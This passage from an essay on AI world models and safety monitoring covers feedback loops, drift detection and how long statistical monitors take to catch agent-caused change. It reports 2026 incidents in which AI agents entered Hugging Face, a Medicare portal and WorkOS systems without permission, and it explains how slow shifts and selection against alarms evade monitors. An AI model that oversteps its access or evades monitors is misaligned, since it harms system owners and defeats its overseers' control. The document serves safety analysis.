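| Year | Forecast | Actual rise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
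| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |

The forecast approaches 20, where it is correct because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Each retraining multiplies the error by the coefficient, 0.5. With a coefficient of 1, the error would stay at 10 points and the forecast would rise by 10 every year. With 1.2, the error would keep growing, from 12 to 14.4 and beyond. For the navigation app, the coefficient is negative because a shorter predicted time attracts more drivers and lengthens the drive. Its errors alternate in sign and shrink only if the coefficient is above −1.

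*Performative Prediction* (2020) proves a general version of this result. If the measure of error is smooth enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, the one that best fits the data it brings about. At that point the residuals average zero and a monitor raises no alarm, even though prices in the town now rise twice as fast as they would without the forecast. The stable model isn't always the most accurate. If prices also became more erratic as the forecast rose, a forecast somewhat below 20 would have a smaller total error.

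Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025), in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, simulated ten rounds in which borrowers changed their financial data in response to a credit model. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.2%. Retraining in every round kept accuracy at about 71%, but required every borrower's outcome immediately, whereas real loans take years to default or be repaid. When borrowers responded to a retrained model each round, their data also ended about 18% further from the original on average than without retraining, and the distance varied much more between runs.

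### The search for good plans finds the model's errors

Suppose a planner chooses among 100 plans that are equally good in reality. Its world model estimates the value of each plan with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is too high by 2.5 on average. If it searches 10,000 plans, the average excess is about 3.9. An engineer who tested the model on randomly chosen plans would rightly find no bias, because the bias comes from picking the highest estimate. Researchers call this selection of overestimated plans model exploitation.

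*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes agents that learn to pass through the walls of a simulated maze because the learned model wrongly allows it. These errors concentrate where the training data are thin. RENEW repairs the model by asking people which of two imagined sequences looks more physically realistic. The question has to be about realism because someone judging performance may prefer the agent that reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by going through a wall. In mazes of ten by ten cells, 1,600 such comparisons, focused on the transitions where an ensemble of models disagreed most, raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%, while comparisons spread evenly raised it only to 93.2%. A program that knew the true maze gave the answers in these experiments, so the results don't show how well human judges would do.

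Learned models can also err systematically in the policy's favour. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares outcomes predicted by robot world models with those in a reference simulation, for four policies on three two-handed tasks. The baseline model tended to predict that the robot would complete the task even after a failed grasp. On the fitted line, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time in the reference simulation appears to succeed about 18% of the time in the baseline's predictions. The paper's own model, which had extra training on what different actions would lead to, removes most of this bias. Its average error in success rates is 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline.

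*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trains a policy for a battle game with ten heroes entirely inside a learned world model, then tests it in the real game. The best policy won 70.2% of real games when playing one of the two sides. But training could also lead the policy to stop fighting. Its kills, deaths and wins in the real game then fell together, and no measurement inside the world model revealed the decline.

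*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if an agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, its world model ranks at least one worse policy above a better one, unless the model ranks all policies exactly as the world does or rates them all equal. So a model that can't tell some, but not all, policies apart also gets the order of at least one pair wrong. The result still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies. It covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and according to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

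The paper therefore also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before the reversals become large. Let rewards be between 0 and 1 per step, let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of what follows any state and action, and let ε be the largest reversal that the designer can tolerate. Planning is safe in this sense up to a horizon of

H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

steps. If the designer tolerates a reversal worth one step's full reward, an error δ of 1% gives a horizon of 11 steps. An error of 0.01% gives 101, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold.

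Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. The paper attributes this to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step, and notes that the models for other tasks may be less accurate.

### Removing a condition the model took for granted

Suppose the family with the freezer, who relied on power that had never failed, install a program that cuts their electricity bill by switching off sockets. Its world model learned from a year of recordings in their house. In every recording the freezer's socket was on and the temperature was −18 °C, so the model may predict −18 °C whatever the program does. Switching off the freezer would then appear to save money without doing harm. In Cartwright's terms, the program removes the shielding that the old rule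 depended on. A storm might cut the freezer's power once in ten years, but the program would do it every night. A simple check could block the action, but only if someone had recorded that the socket was always on.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a more serious case, in which a robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person. A driving model can ignore the space under the car for millions of miles without making a wrong prediction, because people end up there only through a collision.

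### The agent's choices limit the evidence

A bank that uses a model to decide on loans learns only whether approved applicants repay. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, list this among the feedback loops that distort later training data. Suppose the bank rejects anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%, and the model predicts a 15% risk in a district where the true risk is 5%. The bank then makes no loans there, so it never observes the repayments that could reveal the error, and the model's residuals on approved loans may still be small.

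A controller that compensates for a fault can hide it. Suppose full brake pressure used to slow a car at 6 m/s² and now, with worn pads, slows it at only 4.2. In ordinary traffic the planner commands 3 m/s², and a controller adjusts the pressure until the car slows at that rate. This takes 50% of full pressure with good pads and 71% with worn ones. A monitor that compares commanded with actual deceleration but doesn't read the pressure will miss the fault until the first emergency, when the planner commands 6 m/s² and the car slows at only 4.2.

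A better controller can hide a fault in this way for longer. A monitor should therefore compare the controller's effort with its result, for example by using a residual based on brake pressure and deceleration.

### Why an ordinary detector can't name the cause

Suppose house prices rose by 15% this year instead of 10%. The published forecast could have caused this, or a new factory could have brought more buyers to the town. If the prices are the same in both cases, a test that receives only prices, such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov or CUSUM, gives the same result and can't distinguish the two causes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) makes a similar point about drift in general. It classifies changes by which part of the data's causal structure they alter, because a purely statistical description doesn't explain why a model is failing.

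Knowing the cause matters because acting on a prediction can make a correct model look wrong or hide a model's error. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two medical models. One predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge, so that staff can prevent it. Suppose it correctly gives a group of patients a 20% risk, and follow-up calls reduce the rate to 12%. A residual monitor raises an alarm, although the model was right about what would have happened without the calls. The other model predicts death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of its prediction and the patient dies, the residual is small, even if the patient could have lived.

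### Leaving part of the world alone

The most direct remedy is a randomised hold-out, a randomly chosen part of the world that the agent doesn't touch. Suppose a forecaster picks 50 of 100 similar towns at random and publishes no forecasts for them. If prices rise by 10% there and by 15% in the others, the forecasts caused the difference. If they rise by 15% in both groups, something else caused the rise. If they rise by 12% and 17%, the forecasts added five points, and something else added two points everywhere compared with the first case.

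Towns differ for many reasons, so the comparison needs enough towns in each group. If the rise varies between towns with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two groups of 50 has a standard error of 0.8, and a five-point effect is easy to detect. Detecting a one-point effect at three standard errors takes almost 300 towns in each group.

The agent's influence can also reach the hold-out. If sellers in the untouched towns read their neighbours' forecasts and respond half as strongly, prices there rise by 12.5%, and the comparison shows only half the true effect. Hold-outs also deprive people of possible help. To measure the effect of its follow-up calls, a hospital has to withhold them from some patients it considers at high risk, which is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the calls work.

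Staggered deployment provides a hold-out without permanently excluding any region from the forecasts. The forecaster releases the forecasts in one region per quarter, in random order, and the regions still waiting serve as the hold-out. An outside change, such as a cut in interest rates, would usually affect all the regions at once. If prices in each of four regions instead jump in the quarter of that region's release, coincidence is a poor explanation, because jumps in random order would match the order of release only once in 24 times. The comparison ends when the last region joins, so a response that takes years to develop can go unnoticed.

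### Reversing predictions on purpose

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD), a detector for agent-caused drift. It applies to a model that sorts a stream of cases into two classes, such as good and bad loan applicants. CB-PDD replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern and checks whether the stream changes in response.

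1. The detector divides the range of one input into two groups. It predicts class 1 for every case in one group and class 0 for every case in the other, whatever a trained model would predict.
2. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, it swaps the two predictions. It then keeps swapping them after every trial.
3. For each trial and each class, it compares the first and last few cases to find how much more or less common that class has become. It records these changes separately for cases that it predicted correctly and cases that it predicted wrongly.
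4. At the end, a standard statistical test checks whether the two sets of changes differ.

If approving a loan encourages similar people to apply, such applicants become more common during the trials in which the pattern is to approve them. An outside trend doesn't depend on when the pattern swaps, so it usually affects both sets of changes about equally.

Gower-Winter and colleagues had no public data containing known agent-caused drift, so they built artificial streams of 100,000 cases, usually in trials of 1,000, and ran each setting 50 times. Every source of cases started with a random weight between 0 and 1, which determined how often it produced a case. Each prediction that triggered the feedback changed the weight by a fixed amount. The next table gives the results for a self-defeating loop, in which such predictions make similar cases rarer.

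| Change in weight per prediction | Runs in which CB-PDD detected feedback |
|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

Longer trials improved detection because the feedback had more time to build up. Across all experiments, CB-PDD raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs without feedback. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they had set the statistical test to a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a single detection is weaker evidence than it would be at that rate.

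They also compared CB-PDD with two ordinary drift detectors. ADWIN, which watches the incoming data for changes, detected all but the weakest effects when it ran alongside a simple classifier that caused feedback. It did better than CB-PDD in that test, but it can't distinguish this feedback from an outside change. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's errors increase, never detected the feedback, because the feedback made the classifier more accurate in these streams.

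CB-PDD handled sudden outside changes unless they happened more often than the pattern swapped. A slow drift can still cause errors if cases move from one group to the other within a trial. In tests that added artificial feedback to real datasets, it detected nearly all but the weakest effects in the data on water quality and loans. It failed at every effect strength in the data on credit-card fraud because only 0.172% of the cases were fraudulent.

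The trained model also makes drift harder to detect. The detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when the simple classifier handled a quarter of the cases and CB-PDD the rest, and to 4% when each handled half. The classifier's predictions soon drove the stream to a stable state, leaving no more drift to detect. CB-PDD therefore works best before the trained model has had much influence on the stream.

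CB-PDD keeps swapping its predictions, so every kind of case gets the wrong prediction in half of the trials it controls. A bank using it would deliberately reject some good applicants and approve some bad ones. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical or unethical in some settings, which would need another method.

### Small test signals

Engineers can often learn what they need from much smaller disturbances. Take a heating controller that keeps a room near its target temperature. Let x be the difference from the target, and u the heater's output above or below its normal level. The next difference is

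x′ = a·x + b·u

plus random disturbances. If the controller always sets u = −0.5x, then x′ = (a − 0.5b)·x. A house with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8 gives x′ = 0.5x. A draughtier house with a heater half as strong, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, also gives x′ = 0.5x. No amount of ordinary operating data can separate the two, although they would respond very differently if somebody changed the controller.

Adding a small random amount to u makes it possible to tell the two values of b apart, because the temperature no longer fully determines what the heater does. Suppose the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C and this test signal is randomly +0.1 or −0.1. After 400 steps, the standard error of the estimate of b is 0.1, so 0.8 and 0.4 are four standard errors apart. The signal makes the temperature vary about 8% more in the house with the stronger heater. A signal half as large would disturb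 the temperature less but need 1,600 steps to give the same precision.

The forecaster can do something similar with predictions. If half the towns get a forecast of 14% and the other half a forecast of 16%, prices rise by 17% in the first half and 18% in the second. The forecasts differ by two points and the outcomes by one, which gives the coefficient of 0.5. A factory boom that adds two points everywhere doesn't affect this estimate. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses a learning method of this kind, which deploys two slightly different models, one to each half of the population, and moves towards whichever does better.

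Small signals reveal only the effects of small actions, just as gentle braking doesn't reveal how well a car will grip in a hard stop. Braking hard on an open road would test that grip, but the car could be hit from behind.

### Using the agent's log

The agent usually keeps a record of its actions, which a monitor can use as an extra predictor with almost no extra work. If past forecasts varied for reasons unrelated to the market, fitting a line to the forecasts and price rises gives the coefficient of 0.5.

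The method fails when the actions follow the outside change. Suppose a town is booming and prices rise by 10%, 11% and 12% in successive years. Each year's forecast repeats the last observed rise and has no effect on prices. In the log, each extra point of forecast goes with one extra point of price rise, which falsely suggests a strong feedback. Random test signals solve this problem because the analyst knows that nothing in the market caused them, so a log of the signals is enough to measure their effect.

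*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies a related idea to changes in an organisation's own data processing. The organisation's tools already record how they compute each input, so engineers can reproduce a recorded change on older reference data and test the model on the result. This separates the effect of the processing change from that of a change in the population.

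### Both kinds of change at once

Real shifts usually mix the agent's influence with outside change. Lee and Zrnic write the data distribution at time t as

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)·D(θ) + αₜ·Pₜ

where D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, Pₜ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is the outside part's share.

The part of the world that forecasts don't affect can stabilise retraining. If house prices respond to the forecast with a coefficient of 1.2, retraining never settles. But if 20% of sellers ignore forecasts, the coefficient for the whole town is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and retraining converges, though slowly. If those sellers' prices keep changing for other reasons, the stable point that retraining converges to also moves. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra error of retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, is at most a constant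 plus an amount proportional to the total distance the stable point moves.

In a simulation based on credit records of 30,000 people, some borrowers adjusted their features to improve their scores and others did not. Increasing the second group's share raised error when that group's features jumped at random in every round, but lowered it when they stayed fixed. The theory tested here describes how retraining performs under a given mixture of the two groups, so finding out how much of an observed shift the model caused still requires an experiment.

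*Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) argues that one model is too small a unit for many AI systems. In these systems, the searchable documents, tools, policies and release tests all change together, and each affects the data used to update the others. For example, an assistant may write a report that enters the document collection it later uses to answer questions. A hold-out that leaves out only the language model would miss this path. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a method.

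### Actions that happen only once

All these remedies need many comparable events or an untouched group, and usually both. Suppose a trading program sells a very large shareholding in one afternoon and the price falls by 8%, but bad news also came out in the same hour. There is only one market, so there is no untouched group for comparison.

| Remedy | What it needs | What is missing for the single sale |
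|---|---|---|
| Randomised hold-out | Similar cases that the agent cannot affect | A second market without the sale |
| Staggered deployment | Several places and time between releases | Any part of the market still waiting |
| CB-PDD | Thousands of cases and reversible predictions | Repetition, and a way to undo the sale |
| Test signals | Small actions that predict the effect of large ones | Evidence that panic doesn't begin at some size |
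| Action log | Earlier actions of the same kind, varied at random | Earlier sales of this size |

The agent could first sell a few shares to measure how much each share sold changes the price. Using that figure to predict the effect of selling the whole holding is an extrapolation, as in the nozzle example, because a sale above a certain size might make other traders sell too.

Knowing how the world responds to a program's predictions can partly replace experience of deploying it. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study what a program can learn from old data alone, before its first deployment. Suppose an app labels roads as busy or quiet, and its designers know that the label "busy" halves the chance of heavy traffic, while "quiet" turns a chance p into 0.7p + 0.3. For a road with a 40% chance of heavy traffic, the designers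 can calculate before deployment that "busy" would be wrong 80% of the time and "quiet" 58%, so either label would be wrong more often than right. Kirev and colleagues prove that learning remains possible for responses of this form, and they extend the analysis to cases where the designers know the strength of the response only approximately. They also prove that learning from old data alone is impossible if the response can be arbitrary.

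Designers can sometimes split a single action into a series of smaller ones. The trading program could sell a hundredth of the holding at a time, at random moments, and compare the price after each sale with the price at moments when it sold nothing. It could then stop if the effect grew faster than the model predicted. An agent that publishes a secret can't do this, because it can't withdraw the secret after seeing how people respond.

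## Whether detection can keep pace with a capable agent

Splitting a large action into small steps helps only if a monitor can detect a problem between one step and the next. Standard change-detection formulas give a rough estimate of how quickly it can do so. The figures below are original estimates based on those formulas, not results from any study of AI agents. They assume a best case in which the residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor knows in advance what form the change will take. The false-alarm interval γ is one million observations.

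### A small shift that stays the same size

Suppose a program buys parts for a factory, and its world model predicts the price of each order. Actual prices scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of £100. If suppliers notice that the program rarely haggles and start charging £10 more per order, the average prediction error shifts by 0.1 standard deviations.

For CUSUM, the alarm threshold b determines both the false-alarm interval and the average delay. With D as the average evidence per observation, which is μ²/2 for a shift of μ standard deviations, the usual approximations are

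γ ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1) / D

delay ≈ (b + e⁻ᵇ − 1) / D

For a shift of 0.1, D is 0.005. A γ of one million then requires a b of about 8.5, and the delay is about 7.5 / 0.005, or 1,500 orders.

| Shift in standard deviations | Extra cost per order | Orders before the alarm | Total extra cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | 24 | £2,400 |
| 0.1 | £10 | 1,500 | £15,000 |
| 0.01 | £1 | 60,000 | £60,000 |
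| 0.001 | 10p | 560,000 | £56,000 |

At 1,000 orders a day, the factory would notice the largest shift within an hour, the next after a day and a half, the third after two months, and the smallest after a year and a half. A monitor that allowed more false alarms would be quicker. Xie and colleagues plot a run in which CUSUM detects a shift of 0.1 after only 60 observations. But they use a threshold of 2, which by the formulas above gives a false alarm about every thousand observations and an average delay of more than 200, so this run was also quicker than average.

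The last column shows that the total loss doesn't keep growing as the shift gets smaller. If harm is proportional to the size of the shift multiplied by the time it lasts, the total peaks at about 770 units, or £77,000, for a shift between those in the bottom two rows. The total falls for smaller shifts because they do less damage per order and chance alone raises an alarm about once in a million orders. A small shift can therefore stay hidden for a very long time, but the loss before the first alarm has a ceiling, which grows with the square root of γ. At a γ of 10,000 the ceiling is only about £7,700, but false alarms are a hundred times as frequent.

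Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, measure damage in much the same way, as the delay multiplied by a quantity that increases with the size of the change. They also prove that approximations like the two above become exact as γ grows and the change shrinks, under conditions they verify for normal distributions.

The ceiling depends on someone acting on the first alarm. In the bottom row, alarms come every 560,000 orders on average, compared with every million when nothing is wrong. An investigator who finds no obvious cause would have good reason to dismiss the alarm as false and reset the monitor, and the factory would go on overpaying.

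It also depends on harm growing in proportion to the money lost. If the factory goes bankrupt after losing £50,000, the shifts of £1 and 10p both ruin it before the alarm, while the more noticeable shift of £10 doesn't. Ma and colleagues similarly point out that a series of individually acceptable driving decisions can end badly. A slightly pushy merge may cause no collision but still set off a wave of braking further back. And if a single action does irreversible harm, such as giving a patient a fatal dose, the detector can't gather more observations in time to prevent it.

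### A shift that keeps growing

Suppliers may also raise their prices a little more with every order. Suppose the shift grows by r standard deviations per observation, so that after t observations it is r·t. Each observation then adds (r·t)²/2 to the evidence on average, and the total after t observations is about r²t³/6. The alarm comes roughly when this total reaches ln γ, which is 13.8 for a γ of one million. Solving for the size of the shift at that moment gives

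shift at the alarm ≈ (6 · r · ln γ)^(1/3)

| Growth r per observation | Observations before the alarm | Shift at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 440 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 94 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |

A change that grows ten times as fast is only about twice as large when the monitor detects it, because large shifts provide evidence much faster than small ones. The total overpaid by then also falls, from about £9,500 in the top row to £2,000 in the bottom row. But many safety problems depend on the size of the shift, not on the accumulated total. A bridge can collapse the first time it is overloaded, even if every earlier load was normal.

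An agent-caused shift can also reinforce itself, like the house prices that ran away when sellers responded too strongly to the forecast. If such a shift doubles every ten observations, the monitor raises its alarm when the shift reaches about 1.9 standard deviations, however small it was at the start. If the fallback takes another 20 observations to start working, the shift doubles twice more and reaches about 7.6 standard deviations. A shift that grows by a steady 0.1 standard deviations per observation would reach only 4 by the time the fallback started working.

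### The fastest change a safety margin can absorb

The same formula gives a limit on how fast the world may change. Suppose a system stays safe as long as the shift is below M standard deviations. For the average alarm to come before that point, the growth r must satisfy

r ≤ M³ / (6 · ln γ)

The change must take at least 6 · ln γ / M² observations to use up the margin. The last column of the next table also includes 20 observations in the time budget for switching to the fallback.

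| Margin M | Fewest observations in which the change may use up the margin | Fastest growth per observation, with an instant response | With a response that takes 20 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 330 | 0.0015 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 83 | 0.012 | 0.0074 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.097 | 0.031 |

When the margin is narrow, detection takes nearly all the available time, so a faster fallback hardly helps. The response takes a larger share of that time when the margin is wide, and here the response cuts the tolerable growth by two-thirds.

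The car's brakes should slow it by 6 metres per second every second, and a drop to 4.2 shifts its speed residuals by one standard deviation. If the car is safe down to 4.2, then for detection to keep pace, the fade from 6 must take at least 83 readings, or about 8 seconds of braking at ten readings a second. Overheating brakes might fade that slowly, but a car that drives onto ice loses its grip at once. These limits are also based on average delays, so a careful designer would allow only slower changes.

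It helps to write the limit in everyday units. If m is the margin in metres or pounds, σ the standard deviation of the noise in the same unit and f the number of observations per second, the tolerable speed of change is

v ≤ f · m³ / (6 · σ² · ln γ)

If a new version of an agent changes the world ten times as fast, its monitor can keep up if it gets ten times as many independent observations per second, if the noise falls to about a third, or if the margin grows by a factor of 2.15. Tolerating more false alarms helps much less, since lowering γ from one million to one thousand only doubles the tolerable speed. Adding sensors helps because independent evidence adds up. A shift of 0.1 in each of 100 independent sensors is as easy to detect as a shift of 1 in a single sensor, so using all 100 sensors instead of one cuts the delay from 1,500 observations to 24.

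On these figures, detection can keep pace with quite fast changes, as long as the best-case assumptions hold.

### Where the best case fails

The monitor needs a precise figure for normal prices, but the factory's model of prices is an estimate. With 10,000 past orders, the average price is uncertain by about £1, so the cases in the bottom two rows of the first table are already undetectable or nearly so. A practical monitor therefore has to tolerate some error. If it accepts any average within £10 of the prediction, a supplier who overcharges by £9 per order never sets off a justified alarm. The ceiling of £77,000 then no longer applies, and after a million orders the factory has lost £9 million.

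Detection also requires a sensor that the changed variable affects. The formulas above all divide by D, which is zero for a variable that affects no sensor, so the delay is unlimited and any alarm is a false one. The freezer's past thaw was such a variable. Some designs unintentionally remove a source of evidence. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes agents that consult a world model for each decision from agents that learned their behaviour inside a model and then act without it. The second kind may carry over the model's mistakes, but it makes no predictions in use, so there are no residuals unless engineers keep the model running beside it.

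Observations also have to arrive as fast as the agent acts. Xie and colleagues point out that a delay of 60 samples lasts one second at 60 samples a second, and two months at one a day. For the factory, each order produces its own observation, so a program that buys faster also gets caught sooner. But a program that approves 1,000 loans a day and learns about defaults after six months has made about 180,000 decisions before the first outcome arrives. No statistical test can shorten this wait, though an early sign such as a missed payment might.

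The last assumption is that engineers foresaw the kind of change. Suppose they list a million forms the change might take and run a separate CUSUM for each. To keep the combined false-alarm interval at one million, each test needs an interval of up to a million million, which only doubles ln γ. A constant shift then takes about twice as long to detect, and a growing shift is about 26% larger at the alarm. So a long list weakens detection only a little. But if the real change isn't on the list and doesn't resemble anything that is, the monitor may be no more likely to sound than if nothing had happened. More computing power allows a longer list, but people or programs still have to think of the right entries.

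### Training against the alarm

An agent penalised for alarms may come to favour changes that raise none, even without intending to. If two ways of doing a task earn the same reward and one sets off the monitor, training with a penalty makes the other more common, whether it is harmless or just not measured by the monitor. For CUSUM, Ramtin and colleagues prove that if the change may shrink as the required mean time to a false alarm, γ, grows, the detection delay can grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm.

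Even without penalizing an agent for setting off the monitor, engineers can select for agents that evade it by discarding every version that sets it off and trying again until one doesn't. If the monitor has a 90% chance of catching each harmful version, independently of the others, and 20 harmful versions are tested, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The monitor is as accurate as before, but the lack of an alarm is now weak evidence that the surviving version is harmless.

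Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks harm well under normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. They discuss it for safety specifications, but it applies equally to monitors. One precaution is to keep some measurements out of training and out of the choice between versions of the agent, and use them only as a check. This protection weakens each time engineers change the agent in response to the results.

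### What the guaranteed-safe proposal says about failing models

In their proposal for guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models to fail at times. They write that a model's assumptions "may hold only part of the time", so the model has to represent where it applies and how uncertain its parts are. They regard this as a reason to use explicit models. Testing also relies on the situations met in use resembling the tests, and the two are likely to diverge over a long period. An explicit model at least provides a list of assumptions to check.

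One proposal for self-driving cars has two levels of protection. In the scenarios it was designed for, the car satisfies a full specification of safe and useful driving. Monitors check whether the model's assumptions about those scenarios still hold and, if they don't, trigger a backup in good time. The backup has to satisfy only a smaller core of safety rules, and its world model assumes less about the surroundings.

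Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a way to prevent some agent-caused shifts. In the ambitious version of their proposal, the world model is a simplification of the laws of physics that has been proved sound, and the specification requires the system to stay within the conditions where those laws are known to be accurate. If the model is accurate inside that boundary, and the proof shows that no permitted action leads outside it, the agent can't take the system out of the domain, so the monitor never has to catch it doing so. But the argument covers only causes that the model includes. They note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data.

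Human behaviour is harder still to model. They doubt that a model of people can be both accurate and understandable, and propose instead that it list everything a person might do, without probabilities, so that the verifier has to prove safety for every possibility. Suppose a pedestrian stands three metres from a car's path. If the model allows for running at 3 m/s, the pedestrian could be in the path after one second, so a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can drive at no more than 5 m/s (18 km/h) to be sure of stopping by then. If the model assumes that pedestrians walk at 1.5 m/s at most, the car may drive at 36 km/h, but then someone has to notice when pedestrians start running.

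Allowing for a wide range of behaviour replaces detection with caution. A model that permits almost anything is rarely wrong, but an agent relying on it can rarely do much. How useful this approach is depends on how much the agent can still achieve within those limits, which varies by task.

### The objection that the world is too complex

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that nobody can build an accurate enough model of something as complicated as an economy or an ecosystem. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that more uncertainty gives a weaker guarantee.

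A critic can reply that the estimate of this uncertainty also has a domain of validity, and that its failure may take a long time to detect. For missions of 1,000 steps, a rise in the model's error rate from one step in 10,000 to one in 1,000 cuts the guarantee from 90% to 37%. One error is weak evidence of this change, since errors were always possible. With a γ of one million, a monitor needs about six errors in quick succession to raise an alarm. At the new rate, the alarm takes about 10,000 steps, assuming that somebody notices every error. By then the system has completed ten missions under a guarantee that no longer holds.

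The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans. Their boldest argument for the proposal is that if such a system can exist, so can a world model that is accurate enough.

An agent's ability to carry out its plans doesn't seem to guarantee a world model good enough for a safety proof. A planner has to predict only the things its plan depends on, whereas a safety proof has to cover the side effects as well. A program that switches off a freezer to save electricity could predict the electricity bill perfectly without predicting that the food will spoil. It could therefore carry out its plan reliably, and do harm, without anyone having an accurate model of the harm. Even an accurate model inside an AI system may be of little use to a verifier if people can't read it.

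Proponents of world models also argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. That is hard to dispute, and it is a good reason to prefer written assumptions to hidden ones, but it doesn't show that a monitor will discover a false assumption in time. A critic can accept this argument and still hold that no available approach is good enough yet for a fast agent in a poorly measured environment.

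Betting monitors that test a whole range of probabilities suit world models of this cautious kind. Ma and colleagues propose checking before each action that the observations are recent, the model applies, the evidence supports the risk estimate and the backup is still feasible. If an action is irreversible and an important uncertainty remains, the system should gather more information, wait, or use its backup. This last rule doesn't depend on the monitor's speed, because the system doesn't take the irreversible action until the uncertainty is resolved.

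### How long detection took in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without permission. Some reports give the dates of both the activity and its discovery.

The best-documented case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI was evaluating were active on Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about activity on its own systems. It connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended.

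On 18 June (19 June in Australia), another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after a review of past activity | 54 |
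| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |

The news reached the prime minister's office about nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

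A later case involved the American software company WorkOS and an AI security tool that a researcher was testing. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the first confirmed access took place on 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, after the bulk download of data had finished.

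In all three cases, the unauthorised access was over before the organisation found the activity or traced it to its own agents. Detection took days or weeks, while some of the activity took hours. A fallback that waits for such an alarm starts too late to stop the current incident, though it can prevent the next one.

These delays don't measure D or γ, however, because none of the accounts describes a validated world model with a statistical monitor of the kind discussed above. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the access by going back through existing records, so most of the 54 days can't be put down to a shortage of observations. In the other OpenAI case, a team had noticed unauthorised agent activity in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)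 summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. Detecting a change sooner helps little if an organisation then takes weeks to understand the alarm.

The number of records makes this harder to fix. OpenAI's review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, and a monitor with one false alarm per million runs would produce a thousand false alarms per billion runs. Someone would have to examine each one or build a second check reliable enough to do so.

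The cases are also a poor sample, because incidents that a monitor stopped in the first minute rarely make the news and undiscovered ones never do. The security company Manifold listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, with a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to public disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). That median is not a typical detection delay, because disclosure can come long after detection, as the Medicare dates show.

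### Limiting the agent until detection is fast enough

If a monitor can't keep up with an agent, the designer can slow the agent down. In the formula for the tolerable speed of change, this means keeping the monitor fixed and limiting v. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face incident. It wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and says that this may mean pacing the development of capabilities.

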